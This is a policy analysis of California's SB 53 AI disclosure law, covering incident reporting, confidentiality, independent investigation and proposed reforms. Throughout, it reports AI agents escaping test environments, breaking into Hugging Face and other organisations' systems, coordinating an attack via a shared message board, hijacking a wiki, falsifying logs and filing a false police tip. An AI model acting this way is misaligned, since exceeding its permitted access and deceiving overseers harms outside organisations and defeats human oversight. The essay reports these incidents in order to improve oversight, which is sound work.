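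The proposal is still a sensible way to present uncertain findings, because legislators could act on "rapidly expanding, with moderate confidence" more easily than on a table of doubtful rates. But the phases would be only as reliable as the data used to assign them. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the popularity of software on a code-sharing website. A state that required developers to report incidents and agent-hours would give its experts much better data.

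### Independent investigation

An agency can use rates and ratios to decide where to look, but not to learn why an incident happened. The company responsible usually investigates, and it may not want to find or publish its own mistakes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that current rules do not reliably lead to such investigations or to improvements across the industry. The EU, for example, received OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach but has no rule requiring an outside investigation.

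OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the breach. Mission Local reports that they found about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A short incident report would have revealed far less. But the conditions of their access excluded several important questions.

| Question | What the conditions allowed |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Covered, but only from 26 June to 13 July |
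| What did OpenAI know in May, and did it respond properly? | Excluded |
| How effective were its safeguards? | Excluded |
| How well did it investigate and fix the problem? | Excluded |

A legislature deciding whether to regulate test environments would most need answers to the excluded questions. It would be unfair to blame METR and Redwood for accepting the conditions, because they had no legal right to enter OpenAI and refusing would probably have meant no outside investigation.

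Aviation shows how a government can investigate companies without their permission. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records, but it can't fine airlines or make safety rules. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid of its conclusions. The Transportation Department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. GovAI similarly wants developers to make plans to fix failures, and someone to check that they carry out those plans.

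Mandatory investigations should be limited to a few serious incidents a year and follow strict security rules. Few people can investigate a frontier model, and many of them work for AI companies or depend on them for access. An investigation also exposes trade secrets and could reveal weaknesses to attackers. These problems do not justify letting the company choose the questions. A state without its own experts could hire an organisation such as METR, pay it from the fees on developers, and set the scope itself.

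Besides rules on preserving data, GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent. Otherwise investigators may know that one of a thousand agents broke into a server, but not which one or who set its task.

### Confidentiality and publication

Governments have made very different choices about how much of a report to publish.

| | Vehicle crashes (NHTSA) | Aviation reports (NASA) | California's AI incidents |
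|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reports public | Yes, monthly | Yes, without identities | No |
| Company named | Yes | No | No |
| What stays confidential | Personal data and up to three fields | Identities | The whole report |
| Public summary | Charts and data files | Database and safety bulletins | Yearly, anonymised and aggregated |

Because California exempts incident reports from records requests, the public will depend on the yearly summary. CalMatters notes that the summary won't identify the models responsible. The Office of Emergency Services must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. SB 53's reporting section doesn't specify how a developer must prove that something is a trade secret.

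NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. A company must mark the exact words it wants to withhold, explain why, and certify its claim. The agency's lawyers then decide whether to accept it. An AI agency could adopt this procedure without making every report public, and it would prevent a developer from labelling a whole document secret because of one sentence.

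NHTSA has a stronger case for openness than an AI agency would, because most facts about a crash are already available from the police. Details of a failed AI test may exist nowhere else, so publishing them could harm the developer more and make it less willing to report. But secrecy also deprives the public of more, since nobody else can supply the information.

When so few companies report, a summary without names can still expose confidential information while telling legislators very little. Suppose eight developers file 14 reports in a year: nine escapes from tests, three falsified logs, one theft of model weights and one other incident. Statistical agencies often withhold small counts to protect identities. If California withheld every count below five, readers would learn only that there were 14 incidents and that nine were escapes. If one developer had already announced eight escapes,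 readers could also work out that the other seven had one between them.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, suggests a better default of keeping reports confidential and making their lessons public. He is responding to a Linux Foundation proposal for an industry-run exchange of AI security findings. Companies might trust such an exchange more than a state agency, but its lessons could stay among its members. Accascina argues that exceptions to publication should be narrow, documented, reviewable and temporary, and that the company involved shouldn't be the only one to judge them.

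A lesson can be useful without naming anyone. Other developers could act on a warning such as "Agents reached the internet through a flaw in software that the test environment trusted; check that your agents can't do the same." Publication of the flaw's details could wait until everyone had fixed it.

A state could combine these approaches:

- **Within days:** a confidential warning to other developers if they may have the same weakness.
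- **Every quarter:** total incidents and agent-hours for all developers together.
- **Within 90 days of a final report:** a public account of the cause and the remedy, naming the developer if the incident is already public.
- **On request:** access to full reports for legislators' technical staff and vetted researchers, under confidentiality rules.
- **After two years:** the names of developers responsible for serious incidents, unless the agency publishes a specific reason to withhold them.

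Developers' names should stay off near misses permanently, because publishing them would discourage the monitoring that finds most of these events.

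## Judging whether a law is working

A legislature should review a disclosure law after its first full year, before companies and officials settle into habits that are hard to change. The review can follow six steps.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Count filings | Compares the reports and summaries each developer sent with the number due | Nobody can say how many arrived |
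| Compare with other sources | Lists incidents known from companies, victims, journalists and courts, and checks which ones the agency heard of first | The agency learned of most incidents from the news |
| Audit a sample | Checks filings against logs and internal assessments, and visits developers that filed nothing | The logs contain serious facts that the filings omit |
| Trace decisions | Asks officials which decisions relied on the filings | Officials can't name one |
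| Estimate the cost | Adds up the hours that companies and the agency spent because of the law | Companies write long documents that nobody reads |
| Revise | Changes the part of the law that failed | The next review finds the same problem |

Someone other than the receiving agency should do this work. New York City's enforcement agency missed most of the possible violations of the city's hiring law that state auditors found. But independent experts on frontier AI are scarce and often change jobs. Members of the writing and advisory groups for Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* have since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. A review team should at least publish its members' recent employers.

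### What California has received

California has not completed the first step, at least publicly. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have disclosed how many critical safety incident reports or internal-use summaries it has received.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services replied that the Office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the reporting threshold. Snow did not say how many reports had arrived. Earlier, Snow had said that the Office "can receive" quarterly summaries, which leaves open whether it had received any.

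Bauer-Kahan had already told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This could mean that companies were ignoring the law, that they had nothing to report, or that they had filed and the legislature didn't know. Outsiders can't find out which with a records request, because the California Legislature exempted both kinds of filing from the public records law.

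A reviewer can still estimate how many summaries to expect. If five to eight large developers each file every three months, the Office should have received 10 to 16 by the end of June and should receive 20 to 32 for the whole year. Developers may choose another reasonable schedule, but they must tell the Office in writing, so the Office should know what is due. It could publish the total without identifying any developer, but the law doesn't require this because the yearly public report has to cover only critical safety incidents.

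The hearing also suggested that legislators misunderstood the trigger. Bauer-Kahan described loss of control as requiring 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, although a single injury is enough. The California State Assembly's background paper listed incidents resulting in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage as those companies must report, but left out the deception category.

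### Incidents known from other sources

The public learned of at least six sets of incidents in 2026 without any help from SB 53's reporting system.

| Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, then OpenAI said its models were responsible |
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic searched its old test logs after OpenAI's announcement |
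| A Meta system gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Meta disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in May | Reuters reported it |
| A Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a test | Google disclosed it in September |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications by mistake | Anthropic disclosed it in October |

The list leaves out the false homicide tip from another Anthropic test and most of the escapes alleged in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI.

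At the August hearing, Snow acknowledged that the state knew of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents through voluntary disclosure. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the German hijacking either. Probably none of the six incidents met the legal trigger, so the companies may have complied perfectly while the state received no reports about any of them. The compliance rate would be zero reports filed out of zero required, which is undefined, and coverage would be zero out of six. A legislature that checked only compliance would miss the problem.

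Widening the trigger might not catch every incident, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident applies only to frontier models. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs, and that one of the models involved in its three cases was not a frontier model. She suggested reconsidering the computing threshold, because less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

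The third step doesn't need an elaborate sample, because the state has so few filings. If six of 30 summaries omitted something important, checking ten at random would give a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking all 30 would take longer but would show which companies were responsible. Access is the harder problem, because SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand the logs or the full assessments. A reviewer in California would need the companies' consent or the Attorney General's help.

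### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

One part of SB 53 had an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its published safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied the allegation.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, the company's first at that level. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

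OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

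Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November under older laws.

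The allegation shows one benefit of the law. Anyone could compare the framework with the safety report, and a broken promise could now lead to a fine. But the company wrote the promise, interpreted it, and chose the tests that determined whether it applied. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's reading and then show that the model had an ability nobody can measure reliably.

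To make these commitments easier to enforce, the law could require companies to specify the test and score that trigger each conditional safeguard, and to apply the safeguard by default if the result is unclear. It could also treat any clarification that narrows a commitment as a change to the framework, which the company would have to publish before the release. Companies might respond by promising less, so the state would also need some minimum standards of its own.

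Some commitments are much easier to check. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project made a second allegation in September, claiming that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. A court would still have to decide exactly what OpenAI had promised and by when, but it wouldn't have to measure a model's autonomy.

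### What the law deserves credit for

Defenders of SB 53 can make three partly true claims: that it made companies publish safety frameworks, created a channel for reports and revealed its own gaps within a year.

The claim about frameworks is weaker than it sounds, because Cal OES says on its website that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. The law made the frameworks compulsory, specified their topics and attached a penalty to breaking them. That could matter a great deal later, since a company under commercial pressure can no longer just withdraw its framework. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", when managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. It assessed the law's text less than two weeks after the law took effect,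 but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports its criticism.

The reporting channel exists. Snow told the hearing that after the summer's incidents, the Office briefed developers on their duties and began writing procedures for serious reports. Ideally, the Office would have done both before the law took effect in January.

Hugging Face and the AI companies revealed the gaps in SB 53 by disclosing incidents it didn't cover. But the law gave legislators a definition to test against those incidents and an agency to question about it. The hearing took place 20 days after OpenAI's announcement. Without SB 53, California might have spent those weeks debating whether to have a reporting law.

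| Result in 2026 | Did SB 53 cause it? |
|---|---|
| Major developers had public frameworks | Mostly not, because they already published them |
| Breaking a framework could lead to a fine | Yes |
| The state had a portal for confidential reports | Yes |
| Developers summarised internal-use risks for the state | Yes, if they filed any summaries |
| OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach | No |
| Anthropic searched its logs for similar incidents | No, OpenAI's disclosure prompted it |
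| METR and Redwood investigated the breach | No, OpenAI let them in |

A reviewer could estimate the law's effect on frameworks more carefully by comparing covered developers with smaller ones. Suppose large developers' frameworks addressed six of the ten required topics before the law and nine afterwards, while smaller developers' went from three to four. The large developers added three topics, but they might have added one of these without the law, so the law's estimated effect is two topics. This estimate would still be uncertain, because most large developers also follow the EU's code of practice and may have added the topics for that reason.

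A law can also be compared with what a stronger one would have achieved. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. Nobody can test either claim, and Wiener has an obvious interest in defending his own bill. But SB 1047 would have required outside audits, while the outside investigators in 2026 could look only where OpenAI let them.

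### Whether anyone used the data, and what it cost

California made several important decisions about AI after the summer, and there is no public sign that SB 53's confidential filings influenced them. The August hearing relied on testimony and companies' published accounts. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that these voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce. The state's November recommendations cite dozens of recent escapes from test environments as a reason to act. The Office of Emergency Services was consulted on that report, so its confidential files may have contributed, but a reviewer should ask for an example.

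The compliance cost should include only work that companies would not have done without the law. Suppose a developer spends 400 hours a year on its framework and transparency reports, 200 on quarterly summaries and 200 on incident procedures. At $250 an hour, that is $200,000. If it would have spent 300 of those hours on its framework anyway, the law's cost falls to $125,000. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and $1 million in total for eight such developers.

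Reviewers should separate the cost of reporting from the much higher cost of better safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 didn't require those measures, and complying with the law would cost much more if California made them compulsory.

### The proposed repairs

OpenAI proposed that on 21 August, 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after it became law. OpenAI now wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect security throughout development.

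According to TNW, OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would close the most embarrassing gap, because it would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring an injury. It probably wouldn't cover the visa applications or the false police tip, because neither model had to bypass any security controls. It also wouldn't require a report if a model disabled its developer's monitoring but never left the company's network.

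Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that monitoring requirements could protect large developers by raising costs for smaller rivals. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often couldn't absorb such costs. Kimura added that the rules might still be necessary. A state could reduce the risk to smaller companies by applying the monitoring duty only to companies that run powerful agents with access to outside systems, whatever their revenue.

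OpenAI's request came in the last days of the legislative session. In September, Governor Newsom issued an executive order instead, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The order convened experts to recommend changes and asked how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. It also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws about outside checks:

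- **SB 813** sets up independent verification organisations. The California Assembly's analysis describes them as "super-auditors" that can assess whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements.
- **AB 1405** creates a state registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version that set minimum standards for audits carried out under state law.

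These laws could improve the supply of auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire one.

The experts' advice went into a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which go much further than OpenAI's request.

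| | SB 53 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for all AI developers |
| Outside checks | None required | Independent testing and verification throughout training, development and use |
| Incident reports | Mostly events that cause harm | A wider range of incidents |
| Emergencies | Report to the state | The state can order an immediate shutdown |
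| AI that designs its own successors | Covered only as part of internal-use risk | The state can cap its development and use |

The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

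### Whether this is still a light-touch regime

A law that adopted all of these recommendations would no longer be light-touch. Mandatory standards, shutdown orders and caps on research control what companies do, even if the fines are small. Only the wider incident reporting fits easily within a disclosure law. Singer and colleagues would not necessarily see this as a failure, since they regard SB 53 as a first step toward better-informed rules. That defence is strongest if the law itself supplies the information, but in 2026 most of it came from other sources.

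Stronger powers would also make good reporting more important. The hacking of Hugging Face lasted less than a week, so a report due 15 days after discovery could easily have arrived too late for an emergency shutdown. The state would need immediate notice from monitors already running. Companies would have more reason to conceal an incident if reporting it could lead the state to shut down a valuable model. If California adopts shutdown powers, it should pair them with log audits and protection for companies that report promptly.

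The EU is an early comparison. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI has told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki, and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

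European officials therefore obtained formal reports on incidents that California's law did not cover. Larger fines may have helped, but the EU also has a broader reporting trigger, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will learn anything from the reports that it couldn't have read in the news.

### Keeping the law up to date

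The right revision depends on which step of the review went badly.

| Finding | Change to consider |
|---|---|
| Known incidents fell outside the trigger | Widen the trigger |
| Companies failed to report incidents inside it | Improve audits, reporter protection or enforcement |
| Reports arrived but lacked important facts | Change the form and let the agency demand answers |
| Reports were good but nobody used them | Hire analysts and give legislators' staff access |
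| A filing cost a lot and informed no decision | Simplify it or drop it |

California's main problem in 2026 was the law's reporting trigger, the definition of a critical safety incident, which the state can't change quickly. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and the law firm O'Melveny notes that the law directs state agencies to keep its requirements current. But the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover that definition, and the Legislature gave the Office of Emergency Services no power to widen it.

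**Agency rulemaking** would be faster than legislation. A bill that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers can make an urgent bill effective at once, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. An agency with power to amend the list of reportable events could have added "unauthorised access to another organisation's system" within weeks by emergency rule, then asked for public comments before making it permanent. The statute could stop the agency from expanding the law indefinitely by limiting its amendments to reporting duties and letting the legislature cancel any change.

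A scheduled review needs a precise deadline. California's Office of Emergency Services also has to publish reviews of the state's response to disasters, and some have taken years. LAist found that the office was still writing its report on the 2017 fire season in early 2026. Its report on the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 began, too late to help with the response to them.

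Part of the reason is an ambiguous deadline. The law requires these reports within 180 days after each "declared disaster". According to a California Legislature analysis of AB 2475, a 2026 bill, the Office counts from the end of the disaster declaration, and some declarations remain open for more than a decade. SB 53 has a similar weakness because it requires yearly incident reports "beginning January 1, 2027" but sets no deadline for the first one. A better rule would require a report by 1 March each year on everything the agency received in the previous calendar year, even if it received nothing.

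The law should also require an extra review when a serious incident becomes public and the agency decides it wasn't reportable. Within 60 days, the agency would have to explain that decision and recommend whether to change what triggers a report. In 2026, this rule would have produced a written explanation by about the end of September, before the state finished its wider recommendations.

An **expiry date** forces legislators to decide whether a law is worth keeping, but the law may lapse for unrelated reasons. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over government spending and didn't revive it until November.

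An AI law could avoid this by putting expiry dates only on individual filing requirements. For example, the requirement to file quarterly internal-use summaries could end after four years unless the legislature renewed it, with the independent review due a year earlier. The duty to report serious incidents would continue. Anything a company files while the legal protection for reporting is in force should stay protected permanently, because companies won't share sensitive information with the state if the legislature's failure to renew that protection could later expose them to lawsuits.
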